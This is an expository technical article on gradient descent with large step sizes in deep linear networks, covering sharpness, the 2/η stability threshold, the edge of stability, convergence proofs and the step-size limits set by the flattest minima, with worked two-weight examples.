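# Gradient descent with large step sizes on linear networks

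## Linear networks, sharpness and the stability threshold

A linear network is a model that multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinear function in between. With L matrices the network has depth L, and for an input x its output is

W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1 x

The product of the matrices is a single matrix, so a linear network can only fit functions that ordinary linear regression can also fit. But training it is different because the error depends on products of weights, which makes the loss non-convex. The loss has saddle points, curves of equally good solutions, and regions where the slope changes very fast. Practical deep networks share these features but are much harder to analyse, so theorists often try an idea on linear networks first.

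The standard way to train such a model is gradient descent, which repeatedly subtracts η times the gradient of the loss from the weights, where η is the step size (or learning rate). Textbook theory sets an upper limit on η that depends on the curvature of the loss. Above that limit, a linear network may converge anyway, oscillate forever, or diverge, depending on the step size, the starting weights and the depth.

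### Loss, Hessian and sharpness

Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, write the loss as

f(θ) = ½ ‖W_L ⋯ W_1 − M‖²

where θ stands for all the weights together, M is the matrix that the network should reproduce, and ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. Regression on data with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance reduces to the same form. Some papers leave out the ½. That doubles every gradient and every curvature, so a step size of 0.1 on the unhalved loss does exactly what 0.2 does on the halved one.

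One step of gradient descent replaces θ by θ − η∇f(θ), where the step size η is fixed and the gradient is taken over all the data. Letting η go to zero gives gradient flow, the smooth path dθ/dt = −∇f(θ). The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of f. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the largest curvature of f in any direction at the current weights.

Every minimum of this loss is a global minimum, and every other critical point is a saddle. Baldi and Hornik proved this for one hidden layer, and Kawaguchi proved it much later for any depth, as Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024) recount in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*. Gradient descent on a linear network therefore never fails to reach a solution because of a bad local minimum.

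### Where the threshold comes from

Take a loss with one variable and constant curvature λ, f(x) = ½λ(x − x*)². Its gradient is λ(x − x*), so a step of gradient descent turns the error x − x* into

(1 − ηλ)(x − x*)

The factor 1 − ηλ determines whether the iterates converge. If ηλ is below 1, the error shrinks and keeps its sign. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the iterates switch sides of the minimum at each step while getting closer to it. At exactly 2 they alternate between two points, and above 2 they move farther from the minimum at each step and diverge. The condition for convergence is therefore λ < 2/η, and 2/η is the stability threshold.

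With many variables, the same calculation holds separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue limits the step size. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with eigenvalues 20 and 1 in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. A step size of 0.09 multiplies the error in the steep direction by −0.8 at each step, and the run converges. A step size of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2, so the error grows sixfold in ten steps, while the shallow direction still converges.

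For losses that are not quadratic, the standard tool is the descent lemma. Suppose the gradient is Lipschitz with constant K, meaning that the curvature nowhere exceeds K in size. Then a single step from θ to θ′ satisfies

f(θ′) ≤ f(θ) − η(1 − ηK/2) ‖∇f(θ)‖²

and the loss falls at every step as long as η < 2/K and the gradient is not yet zero. The weak point is K. A weaker version of the lemma needs the bound only along the path that training takes, but even that version, as Cohen and colleagues point out, requires the sharpness on the path to stay below 2/η. And for linear networks no global K exists. In *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) note that the curvature grows without limit as the weights grow (in a two-layer network, doubling the weights roughly quadruples it). Anyone who wants to use the lemma must first prove that the weights stay in a bounded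 region.

An exact version of the lemma does away with K. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, shows that for any twice-differentiable loss the step d = θ′ − θ changes the loss by

f(θ′) − f(θ) = −(‖d‖² / 2η)(2 − ηr)

where r is the curvature in the direction of the step, averaged along the step with more weight near its start. The loss falls exactly when r is below 2/η. This makes plain something that the lemma hides: sharpness above 2/η does not by itself raise the loss. The loss goes up only once the steps have a large enough component along the sharp direction, and it can take many steps for that component to grow.

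### The edge of stability

By this reasoning, training with sharpness above 2/η ought to fail. Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness throughout training and found something else.

They trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset. With a very small step size, the sharpness rose almost continually during training, which they named progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, where the threshold 2/η is 200, the sharpness rose to 200 and the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as the quadratic calculation predicts. About two hundred steps later the loss spiked, but the run did not diverge. Instead, it entered a phase called the edge of stability, in which the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η for the rest of training while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer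 stretches. When they cut the step size mid-run from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately started rising again until it reached the new threshold of 300.

For a VGG network (a convolutional image classifier) on the full dataset, the sharpness under gradient flow rose from 6.3 to 2227.6. To stay below the stability threshold throughout training, gradient descent would have needed a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, it took 329 steps.

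These were empirical observations without proof, mainly of nonlinear networks, although the test cases included a 20-layer linear network. The sharpness also rose only a little in shallow or wide networks, or on easy data, and these limits matter for linear networks. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), progressive sharpening happens only when the level at which the sharpness would stabilise is above its initial value and the effective learning rate allows the rise.

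### An example with two weights

The smallest linear network with more than one layer has two weights, x and y, and a single data point that maps 1 to 1. Its loss is

f(x, y) = ½(1 − xy)²

Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar use it as their first example, and much of the theory of large steps began with it or with close relatives.

The loss is zero wherever xy = 1, so the minima form a hyperbola with two branches. All of them compute the same function, but they differ in curvature. The Hessian has rows (y², 2xy − 1) and (2xy − 1, x²). On the hyperbola these become (y², 1) and (1, x²), a matrix with determinant x²y² − 1 = 0 and trace x² + y². One eigenvalue is therefore 0, for movement along the hyperbola, and the other is x² + y², for movement across it. Since xy = 1,

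x² + y² = (x − y)² + 2

and the sharpness at a minimum is never less than 2. It equals 2 only at x = y = 1 and at the mirror image x = y = −1. At (2, ½) it is 4.25, and at (10, 0.1) it is about 100.

Very close to a minimum the loss is nearly quadratic, so the earlier calculation applies. A minimum is stable if its sharpness is below 2/η. If its sharpness is above 2/η, it is unstable and almost every small displacement grows. With η = 0.4 the threshold is 5, and the stable minima on the positive branch form an arc from about (0.46, 2.19) to (2.19, 0.46). As η grows, the arc shrinks towards (1, 1), closing up at η = 1, where the threshold is 2. For η above 1, no minimum is stable. This step size, 2 divided by the smallest sharpness of any global minimum, is the flattest-minimum limit. Liang and Montúfar (2025) show in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* that if the product must equal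 some number other than 1, the limit becomes 1 divided by that number's absolute value. For a matrix target whose largest singular value (its greatest stretching factor) is σ₁, Ghosh and colleagues find a smallest sharpness of Lσ₁^(2−2/L), which is again 2 for L = 2 and σ₁ = 1.

Even this small model shows a form of progressive sharpening. On the line x = y, the two Hessian eigenvalues are 3x² − 1 and 1 − x². In a run that starts near zero with a small step, the sharpness first falls from 1 to ½, then rises to 2 as the weights converge to 1. For any η below 1, the threshold is above 2, so the sharpness on this path never reaches it. A linear network sharpens only up to the sharpness of the minimum it is approaching, so training stays stable if that minimum is flat enough.

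### Balanced weights

The minimum the run is heading for depends on the imbalance x² − y², which gradient flow keeps constant. The error is r = xy − 1. Under gradient flow, x changes at the rate −ry and y at the rate −rx, so x² and y² both change at the rate −2rxy and their difference stays the same.

The matrix version works in the same way. For two layers with error matrix E = W_2W_1 − M, gradient flow moves W_1 at the rate −W_2ᵀE and W_2 at the rate −EW_1ᵀ. Multiplying out, W_1W_1ᵀ and W_2ᵀW_2 turn out to have the same rate of change. The argument carries over to each pair of neighbouring layers in a deeper network, and Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, credit it to two papers from 2018, by Arora and colleagues and by Du and colleagues. Weights are balanced when all these differences are zero:

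W_{j+1}ᵀ W_{j+1} = W_j W_jᵀ for every j

Scalar layers are balanced when their weights have equal magnitude. Gradient flow keeps the imbalance between weights exactly constant, so weights that start balanced stay balanced.

In the two-weight example, the imbalance c = x² − y² also determines the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow reaches, if it converges to one. At a minimum, (x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + 4, so the sharpness x² + y² equals √(c² + 4), and a larger initial |c| leads to a sharper minimum.

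Gradient descent with a finite step breaks the conservation law. Each step multiplies the imbalance by exactly 1 − η²r². With a small η, or close to a minimum, this factor is nearly 1 and the imbalance hardly changes. When η and the error are both large, the factor can be far below 1, and a few large steps can then move a run from near a sharp minimum to a much flatter one.

### Four outcomes

A run of gradient descent on a linear network can behave in four ways. The examples in the table are all runs on ½(1 − xy)².

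| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steady convergence | Sharpness stays below 2/η; the loss falls at every step | Start (3, 0.34), η = 0.1. Ends at a minimum with sharpness 9.1; threshold 20 |
| Transient instability | A finite period with sharpness above 2/η, then convergence | Same start, η = 0.3. Loss rises from 0.0002 to 2.2 in nine steps; ends at sharpness 3.2; threshold 6.7 |
| Permanent oscillation | Bounded motion that never settles, because every minimum is unstable | Start (0.9, 0.9), η = 1.1. Ends up alternating between (0.815, 0.815) and (1.116, 1.116) |
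| Divergence | The weights grow without bound | Start (5, 5), η = 0.3. Next come (−31, −31) and (8897, 8897) |

The second run starts very close to a minimum with sharpness 9.1, well above the threshold. The error changes sign and grows by a factor of about 1.7 at each step, until it is large enough for the factor 1 − η²r² to shrink the imbalance substantially. The imbalance then drops from 8.9 to 2.5, and the run settles within five more steps. The last run differs only in its starting point, so η alone does not determine the outcome.

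The third run ends in a period-two orbit, in which gradient descent alternates forever between two points. Larger steps can produce more complicated motion. *From Stability to Chaos* (Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) studies a cubic map that models gradient descent on certain quadratic regression problems, and defines five phases for it: monotonic, catapult (the error rises at times but still goes to zero), periodic, chaotic and divergent. On the line x = y, the quantity η(x² − 1) in the two-weight example follows exactly this map, with η as its parameter. Permanent oscillation includes both the periodic and the chaotic phase, since training doesn't converge in either.

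Whether the edge of stability "persists" in linear networks can mean two things. Cohen and colleagues described a sharpness that stays near 2/η and a loss that keeps falling in the long run. In a transient instability the loss does reach zero, so the open questions are how long the sharpness stays near the threshold and how close to it the sharpness ends. Kreisler and colleagues report a product of four scalar weights whose sharpness settles just below 2/η after a long oscillation, and they count that as the edge of stability. They do not count the two-factor model of Wang and colleagues, because its sharpness falls below the threshold very quickly, as it did in the run above. A later paper from the same group, *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases* by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), uses a looser test, in which the sharpness may first drop below 2/η and then creep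 back up to it as the run converges. They find that the number of starting points that lead to this depends on the regularity of the loss.

In a permanent oscillation, by contrast, the sharpness can stay around 2/η forever while the loss makes no progress. In the third run the threshold is 1.82, the sharpness alternates between 0.99 and 2.74, and the loss alternates between 0.057 and 0.030. A plot of the sharpness smoothed over a few steps would look much like the edge of stability. Litman's formula explains the resemblance. Over one full cycle the changes in loss cancel, so the average curvature along the steps must equal 2/η exactly. Curvature near the threshold is therefore not evidence that a network is still learning. Ghosh and colleagues use "at" the edge of stability for oscillations that die out and "beyond" it for those that last, but other authors use the same name for both.

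## Convergence proofs that require a small step

The earliest convergence theorems for gradient descent on linear networks all describe steady convergence, in which the loss falls at every step. Each proof must show that the weights stay bounded. A bound on the loss does not guarantee this, because one layer can grow while another shrinks, leaving their product unchanged. Gradient flow prevents such growth by keeping the imbalance between layers constant. The imbalance drifts under gradient descent, so these proofs are largely concerned with limiting the drift, which they do by requiring a small step.

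### Balanced weights and a target of full rank

*A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Arora, Golowich and colleagues, 2018) proves that gradient descent converges to a global minimum at any depth L under three conditions on the network and its starting weights. W denotes the product W_L ⋯ W_1, and M denotes the target.

- No hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output.
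- The weights are nearly balanced: each difference W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ has norm at most γ² / (256 L³ ‖M‖^(2−2/L)).
- The initial loss is lower than that of any matrix of deficient rank. Precisely, ‖W − M‖ ≤ σ_min(M) − γ for some margin γ > 0, where σ_min(M) is the smallest singular value of M.

The step size must then satisfy

η ≤ γ^(4−2/L) / (6144 L³ ‖M‖^(6−4/L))

and the loss shrinks at every step by at least the factor 1 − ηγ^(2−2/L). Optimisation theorists call this a linear rate.

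The proof is by induction on the gradient steps. If the singular values of the product are at least γ, the gradient is large compared with the loss, so a small enough step lowers the loss. The product is then no farther from M than before, and every matrix that close to M has singular values of at least γ, so the same argument applies to the next step.

For a network of depth 3 with a single output, a target of norm 1 and γ = ½, meaning that the initial product lies within ½ of the target, the bound on the step size is 0.5^(10/3) / (6144 × 27), or about 6 × 10⁻⁷. The flattest minimum of this network has sharpness 3 and loses stability only at η = 2/3, which is about 1.1 million times larger. Starting within 0.1 of the target (γ = 0.9) raises the bound to only 4 × 10⁻⁶. With γ = ½ and the largest permitted step, the theorem guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of a million after about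 58 million steps. In the paper's experiments, a three-layer network on a regression task with 128 features needed a few hundred steps or fewer, using a step size and initial scale chosen by search.

The constants are extremely loose, but Arora and colleagues give examples in which training fails without the conditions on the starting weights. For the two-weight loss ½(1 − xy)², the starting point (½, −½) is perfectly balanced but lacks the margin, and gradient descent with a small step converges from there to the saddle at the origin. With one output and random weights near zero, the product of the weights points to the correct side about half the time, so the probability of meeting the third condition is close to 0.5. Smaller initial weights are better balanced but leave a smaller margin, which slows the guaranteed convergence.

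If all layers start at the identity matrix, the weights are exactly balanced, and the convergence proof requires M to lie within ½ of the identity. An earlier proof by Bartlett, Helmbold and Long required M to lie within 1/(10e), about 0.037, of the identity unless M was positive definite.

### Wide layers and random weights

Practitioners do not normally check a network's distance from the target when they initialise it. In *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Du and Hu (2019) remove the conditions on balance and margin by making the hidden layers wide. They draw every weight from a standard Gaussian distribution and multiply the network's output by 1/√(m^(L−1)d), where m is the hidden width and d the output dimension, so that the network preserves the size of its input on average.

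Their proof follows the outputs and leaves the individual weights in the background. If u is the vector of all outputs on the training data and y the vector of targets, one step gives

u′ − y ≈ (I − ηP)(u − y)

where P is a positive semidefinite matrix that depends on the current weights. This is the quadratic calculation again, with P in place of the Hessian. (At a minimum with zero loss, the largest eigenvalue of P is exactly the sharpness.) In a wide network each weight matrix has to move only a little relative to its size, so the eigenvalues of P stay within constant factors of their initial values, and the errors shrink much as they do in ordinary linear regression.

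This requires a width of a constant times L·r·κ³·d, up to logarithms and for a target of moderate size, where r is the rank of the input data X and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX. The permitted step size is η ≤ d/(3L‖X‖²), where ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of X.

*Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) replaces the Gaussian matrices with scaled random orthogonal ones. The required width then no longer depends on depth, and the step can be slightly larger, η ≤ d/(2L‖X‖²). Under either initialisation, the number of steps needed to reach a loss of ε grows like κ log(1/ε), as it does for regression with a single matrix.

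These step sizes are much larger than the bound of Arora and colleagues allows. With orthogonal weights, the largest eigenvalue of P at the start is exactly L‖X‖²/d, so the usual limit of 2 divided by that eigenvalue is 2d/(L‖X‖²). Hu and colleagues permit a quarter of this limit, and Du and Hu permit about a sixth of the corresponding limit for wide Gaussian networks. In exchange, the proofs require a minimum width that includes an unspecified large constant.

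A second gap arises because large random weights start gradient descent near minima much sharper than the flattest one, and these proofs keep it there. Suppose the network has depth L, width m and d outputs, the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, with equal variance, scaled so that XXᵀ is the identity), and the target's largest singular value is 1. Rescaling the weights then shows that the step-size limit at the flattest minimum is (m/d)^(1−1/L) times the limit near the start, 2d/L. This factor is about 22 for a network with depth 3, width 1,000 and ten outputs. The step sizes in these theorems are therefore close to the limit for minima near the start but far below the limit for the network as a whole.

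For Gaussian weights, the requirement that width grow with depth is close to unavoidable. Hu and colleagues show that if all widths in a network of depth L stay below roughly L^(1−a) for some a > 0, then with probability at least 0.9 the loss stays between 0.4‖Y‖² and 0.6‖Y‖² for a number of steps exponential in L^a. Here Y holds the training targets. The loss is so flat in this region that the result holds for every step size up to another exponential in L^a, so an ordinary large step does not help.

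### Bounding the drift in balance

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege, 2021) proves convergence without requiring wide layers or a start near the target. Hidden layers may be narrower than the input and output, as in an autoencoder. The paper uses the loss f = ½‖Y − W_L ⋯ W_1X‖² and assumes that XXᵀ is invertible.

The central quantity is the balancedness constant. A set of weights has balancedness constant δ if every difference W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ has largest singular value at most δ. Such weights cannot hide large layers behind a small product, because

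‖W_j‖² ≤ ‖W‖^(2/L) + (L+1)²δ for every layer j

where ‖·‖ is now the largest singular value. If the loss has not risen above its initial value f(0), the product obeys ‖W‖ ≤ R, with R = (√(2f(0)) + ‖Y‖)/σ_min(X). Hence ‖W_j‖² is at most S = R^(2/L) + (L+1)²δ. Bounded layers give bounded curvature, and along the next step no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds

B = 2eL S^(L−1) ‖X‖² + √e L S^(L/2−1) ‖XYᵀ‖

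in size. The descent lemma now works with B as its constant. If η ≤ 2(1 − s)/B for some s between 0 and 1, the loss falls by at least sη‖∇f‖².

It remains to show that δ stays valid. Multiplying out one update of W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ, the terms of order η cancel, for the same reason that gradient flow conserves the imbalance. The terms left over are of order η² and involve squared gradients. Added up over the whole run, they contribute at most

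2η · Σ η‖∇f‖² ≤ 2η f(0)/s

because the sum of all decreases in the loss cannot exceed f(0). The total drift is therefore proportional to the step size, however long training lasts. If the initial balancedness constant is αδ with α < 1, there is room for a drift of (1 − α)δ, and a suitable choice of s turns both requirements into one condition:

η ≤ 2(1 − α)δ / (4f(0) + (1 − α)δB)

Under this condition, the induction holds because limited drift keeps the weights bounded, which limits the curvature. With limited curvature, the loss falls, and this limits the drift at the next step. Du, Hu and Lee used this kind of induction for two layers in 2018, and Nguegnang and colleagues extended it to any depth.

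For analytic functions, which include polynomials such as f, Łojasiewicz's theorem rules out the possibility that a bounded sequence with falling loss drifts along a valley of minima without converging. In the version for discrete steps by Absil, Mahony and Andrews, a bounded sequence converges to a single point if each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the gradient norm times the distance moved. If the step size is constant, the gradient at that point must be zero, because otherwise the decreases would add up to more than f(0).

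The limit could still be a saddle. With two layers, the relevant saddles all have a direction of negative curvature, and gradient descent with a constant step converges to such saddles only from a set of starting points with measure zero. Almost every start in a bounded region therefore leads to a global minimum, provided that the step satisfies the condition for the whole region. With three or more layers, some saddles have no negative curvature, such as the origin of ½(1 − xyz)², where the Hessian is zero. The theorem then guarantees only that, for almost every start, the limiting product is the best fit among matrices of some rank k. The proof does not determine k, which may be too low. The full result is conjectured to hold at every depth.

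With δ chosen well, the largest step size that Nguegnang and colleagues permit falls roughly like 1/L³ for fixed R and fixed data, whereas the flattest-minimum limit falls only like 1/L when the target's largest singular value is 1. For a scalar network of depth 3 with target 1, equal weights and an initial product of ½, the best δ gives η ≤ 0.027. This is about 45,000 times what Arora and colleagues permit from the same start, but about 1/25 of the flattest-minimum limit, which is 2/3. Arora and colleagues also prove a rate of convergence, which Nguegnang and colleagues do not.

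Their experiments measure how loose the bound is on larger networks, with 70 inputs, 70 outputs, 210 samples, a target of rank 2 and balanced initial weights. The theoretical step sizes were 7.73 × 10⁻⁴ at depth 2, 1.29 × 10⁻⁴ at depth 3 and 3.91 × 10⁻⁵ at depth 5. Gradient descent still converged with a slowly decaying step size that began at 0.01, which is 13, 78 and 256 times those values. At depth 3, the step size would have taken billions of iterations to decay to the theoretical bound. A schedule that began at 0.05 diverged, so some limit is necessary, but the proven one is too low by one to two orders of magnitude, and the gap widens with depth.

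### General starting weights and local descent lemmas

Imbalance complicates all of these proofs except those for wide layers, but it can also help convergence. For ½(1 − xy)², the squared gradient is 2(x² + y²) times the loss, and x² + y² is at least |x² − y²|, so a large imbalance keeps the gradient from vanishing before the loss does. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) uses this idea to prove that gradient flow on two-layer networks converges exponentially, at a rate that depends on the imbalance and the margin at the start.

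Xu, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient Descent for Finite Width Over-parametrized Linear Networks*, extended the result to finite steps. They show that the imbalance changes by order η over the entire run, so sufficient imbalance or margin at the start still gives a linear rate. Neither near-balance nor very wide layers are necessary. The largest permitted step is the smaller of the positive roots of two cubic polynomials, whose coefficients depend on the data, the initial loss, the imbalance and the margin.

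Two years later, much the same group replaced the missing global constants by local ones. Convergence at a linear rate follows from two ingredients: a descent lemma, and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality ½‖∇f‖² ≥ μf, which says that the gradient is large wherever the loss is. For a linear network the inequality has no useful global constant either, because the gradient vanishes at the origin and the loss does not. Xu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent*, prove that at step t both hold with constants μ_t and K_t that depend on the current weights. Their loss can be any smooth, strongly convex function of the product, with curvature at most K. Then

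K_t = K(σ_max²(W_1) + σ_max²(W_2)) + terms that vanish with the loss

and the loss falls whenever η < 2/K_t. In the two-weight example, K_t tends to x² + y², the sharpness at the minimum, so close to a minimum the local lemma recovers the exact threshold.

The convergence theorem of Xu and colleagues, which covers a whole run rather than one step, requires a small initial step η₀. The step can then grow as long as it stays below both (1 + η₀²)^(t/2) η₀ and 1/K_t. The second cap is half the local limit. The first grows slowly, taking about 3,500 iterations to double when η₀ = 0.02. In simulations on networks with ten inputs, ten outputs and 500 to 4,000 hidden units, their schedule nevertheless converged faster than the 2023 rule or a backtracking line search, which tries out step sizes at every iteration.

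How much larger a step these results permit depends on the starting point. The table gives the bounds for ½(1 − xy)² from a balanced start with xy = ½ and from the unbalanced point (3, 0.34). The 2023 theorem's bounds use ½ and 3/2 for two free constants, as in that paper's simulations.

| Source of the bound | Largest step, x = y = √½ | Largest step, (3, 0.34) |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | 0.0000025 | not covered |
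| Nguegnang and colleagues | 0.060 | 0.0023 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2023 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 (first step) | below 0.024 | at most 0.11 |
| Stability limit of the minimum that gradient flow reaches | 1 | 0.22 |

From the balanced start, the newer theorems allow no larger a step than Nguegnang and colleagues' theorem, but they also prove a linear rate. From the unbalanced start, Xu and colleagues' 2023 bound on the step is about 17 times larger. Nguegnang and colleagues' bound on the weights includes the imbalance, 8.9, multiplied by nine, whereas Xu and colleagues use the same imbalance to guarantee a large gradient.

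For a single step from the balanced start, the local descent lemma permits η up to about 0.72. The convergence theorem limits η to less than 0.024 because it must also control the weights over the rest of the run. For networks with one input and one output, Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, obtain a linear convergence rate with step sizes of about 2 divided by the sharpness.

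### Why the loss may never rise

Each of these proofs shows that the loss falls and also uses that decrease to control the weights. Arora and colleagues use it to keep the product away from rank-deficient matrices. In wide networks, the loss decays geometrically, so the gradients are summable and every weight matrix stays near its initial value. Nguegnang and colleagues bound the drift by summing the decreases in the loss, and the two theorems on general starting weights also rely on steady decay to limit the change in imbalance. If the loss rose at even one step, the induction would fail because the proof could no longer bound the weights at the next step.

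Smaller constants would not remove this restriction, so these methods cannot handle a run in which the loss spikes. For the transient instability that starts at (3, 0.34) with η = 0.3, the drift bound 2ηf(0)/s with s = ½ would limit the change in imbalance to 0.00024. A proof that covers this run has to allow a drift more than 20,000 times larger, because the run would never reach a stable minimum without that drift.

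## Proofs that too large a step cannot converge

The theorems above identify safe step sizes, while other results identify step sizes at which convergence is impossible. A minimum with sharpness above 2/η repels nearby iterates, so if even the flattest minimum is that sharp, a run has no minimum to converge to. Making this argument rigorous requires a formula for the smallest sharpness and a proof that infinitely many repelling minima cannot together attract a sizeable set of starting points.

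### The flattest minimum of a product of scalars

Take L scalar weights and a target σ > 0, with loss ½(w_1w_2⋯w_L − σ)². At a minimum the product equals σ, so its derivative with respect to w_i is σ/w_i. The error is zero there, which removes every term of the Hessian except the products of these first derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is therefore σ²/(w_iw_j). Such a matrix has a single non-zero eigenvalue, the sum of its diagonal entries, so the sharpness is

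σ²/w_1² + σ²/w_2² + ⋯ + σ²/w_L²

Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020) derive this sum in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* and find its smallest value. The L terms always multiply to σ^(2L−2), and positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. At the flattest minima every weight therefore has magnitude σ^(1/L), and the sharpness is Lσ^(2−2/L). The flattest-minimum limit follows:

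η = 2 / (Lσ^(2−2/L))

| Depth | Limit for σ = 1 | Limit for σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.0032 |

In ordinary regression (L = 1), the limit is 2 for every target. With more layers, the limit depends on the target, and this dependence grows stronger with depth. Raising σ from 1 to 10 lowers the limit by a factor of 10 at depth 2 and 63 at depth 10.

For a target σ below 1, adding layers can make the flattest minimum flatter, but only up to a depth of about −2 ln σ. With σ = 0.1, the smallest sharpness is 0.2 at depth 2, 0.126 at depth 5 and 0.158 at depth 10. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) gives a simpler rule for balanced minima, based on a measure of dataset difficulty, Q. Depth raises the sharpness if Q is above 1 and lowers it if Q is below 1. For one data point that maps 1 to σ, Q is σ², and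 the rule can fail when Q is below 1. For example, with σ = ½, going from depth 2 to depth 3 raises the smallest sharpness from 1 to 1.19.

The flattest minima also have the smallest sum of squared weights, so a penalty on that sum removes the sharp ones. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves that, with such a penalty, all the scalar layers have the same magnitude at every minimum. The minima then differ only in the signs of their weights, and all have the same sharpness.

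### The same limit for matrices

The limit for matrix networks is older than this derivation. Nar and Sastry (2018) proved it in *Step Size Matters in Deep Learning* by following the error matrix E = W_L⋯W_1 − M rather than the weights. For whitened data, one step of gradient descent gives

E′ = E − η Σ_i A_iA_iᵀ E B_iᵀB_i + higher-order terms

where A_i is the product of the layers above layer i and B_i the product of the layers below it. A minimum can be stable only if the linear map in the sum has no eigenvalue above 2/η.

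Let u and v be the left and right singular vectors that belong to the target's largest singular value, σ₁. Applying the map to the matrix uvᵀ shows that its largest eigenvalue is at least

Σ_i ‖uᵀA_i‖² ‖B_iv‖²

Let p_i be the length of v after it passes through i layers. The remaining layers must map it to σ₁u, so ‖uᵀA_i‖ is at least σ₁/p_i, and the i-th term of the sum is at least σ₁²p_{i−1}²/p_i². The ratios p_i/p_{i−1} multiply to σ₁, just as the scalar weights multiplied to σ, so the same inequality gives a sharpness of at least Lσ₁^(2−2/L). This bound does not depend on the target's smaller singular values. With depth 3 and η = 0.1, for example, no minimum is stable if the target's largest singular value exceeds 4.1.

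This is only a lower bound on the sharpness. Mulayoff and Michaeli's theorem for matrices shows that some minimum attains it, provided no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. Their construction lines up the singular vectors of neighbouring layers and gives each layer the L-th roots of the target's singular values. The formula therefore gives the exact step size below which at least one minimum is stable and above which none is. Mulayoff and Michaeli also show that, at any flattest minimum, each layer stretches the signal v by a factor of σ₁^(1/L).

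The other directions have more freedom. Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found an exact formula for the sharpness at every minimum, which Mulayoff and Michaeli had considered intractable. With two layers it is

σ_max(W_1)² + σ_max(W_2)²

where σ_max is the largest singular value. A two-layer minimum is therefore flattest whenever both layers have largest singular value √σ₁, even if they are unbalanced elsewhere. For the target diag(11, 2, 1), the layers diag(√11, 3, 1) and diag(√11, ⅔, 1) reach the smallest possible sharpness, 22, although the second entries are 3 and ⅔. This corrects a claim by Ghosh and colleagues that flattest minima are always balanced. Balanced minima are flattest, but the converse fails. The step-size limit stays the same.

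### Data with unequal variances

Real inputs are rarely whitened. Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, drop that assumption for networks with one output. Let w* be the shortest vector of regression coefficients that minimises the loss, a the mean square of the inputs along the direction of w*, and Λ the largest mean square in any direction. With a loss of half the mean squared error, the smallest sharpness S_min satisfies

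La‖w*‖^(2−2/L) ≤ S_min ≤ √((2L−1)Λ² + (L−1)²a²) ‖w*‖^(2−2/L)

If w* points along the direction in which the inputs vary most, then a = Λ and the two bounds are equal. Otherwise they differ, but the relative gap closes as depth grows. With Λ = 4a, the upper bound is about three times the lower one at depth 3, but only 1.14 times at depth 100. In both cases, the smallest sharpness eventually grows in proportion to depth, and the largest usable step shrinks accordingly.

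In experiments on linear networks with Gaussian initial weights, training failed above a critical step size, which was the same for a wide range of initial scales and matched the predicted 2/S_min at each depth tested. Training succeeded below this step size even when the initial sharpness was well over 2/η. Runs from small initial weights ended at a sharpness fairly close to S_min, whatever the step size. Larger initial weights led to sharper minima, until the final sharpness levelled off at 2/η.

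A result by Marion and Chizat partly explains the runs from small weights. If the data's covariance matrix is invertible and the initial weights are small enough, gradient flow ends at a minimum whose sharpness is at most 4Λ/λ times S_min, where λ is the matrix's smallest eigenvalue. For whitened data the factor is 4 at any width or depth, so this minimum is stable for step sizes up to at least a quarter of the limit for the flattest minimum.

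### From repelling minima to failed runs

An unstable minimum repels nearby iterates, but a run can still converge to it by landing on it exactly. On ½(1 − xy)² with η = 1.1, every minimum is unstable, but a run from about (0.5766, 0.5766) reaches (1, 1) in one step and stays there. A run from (0.58, 0.58) lands about 0.003 from 1 in each coordinate, and the error then grows by a factor of about 1.2 per step. Nar and Sastry give a simpler example, the convex function ⅔|x|^(3/2), whose curvature is infinite at its minimum. Gradient descent reaches zero only from a countable set of points, such as η² and −η². From any other point, it ends up alternating between η²/4 and −η²/4.

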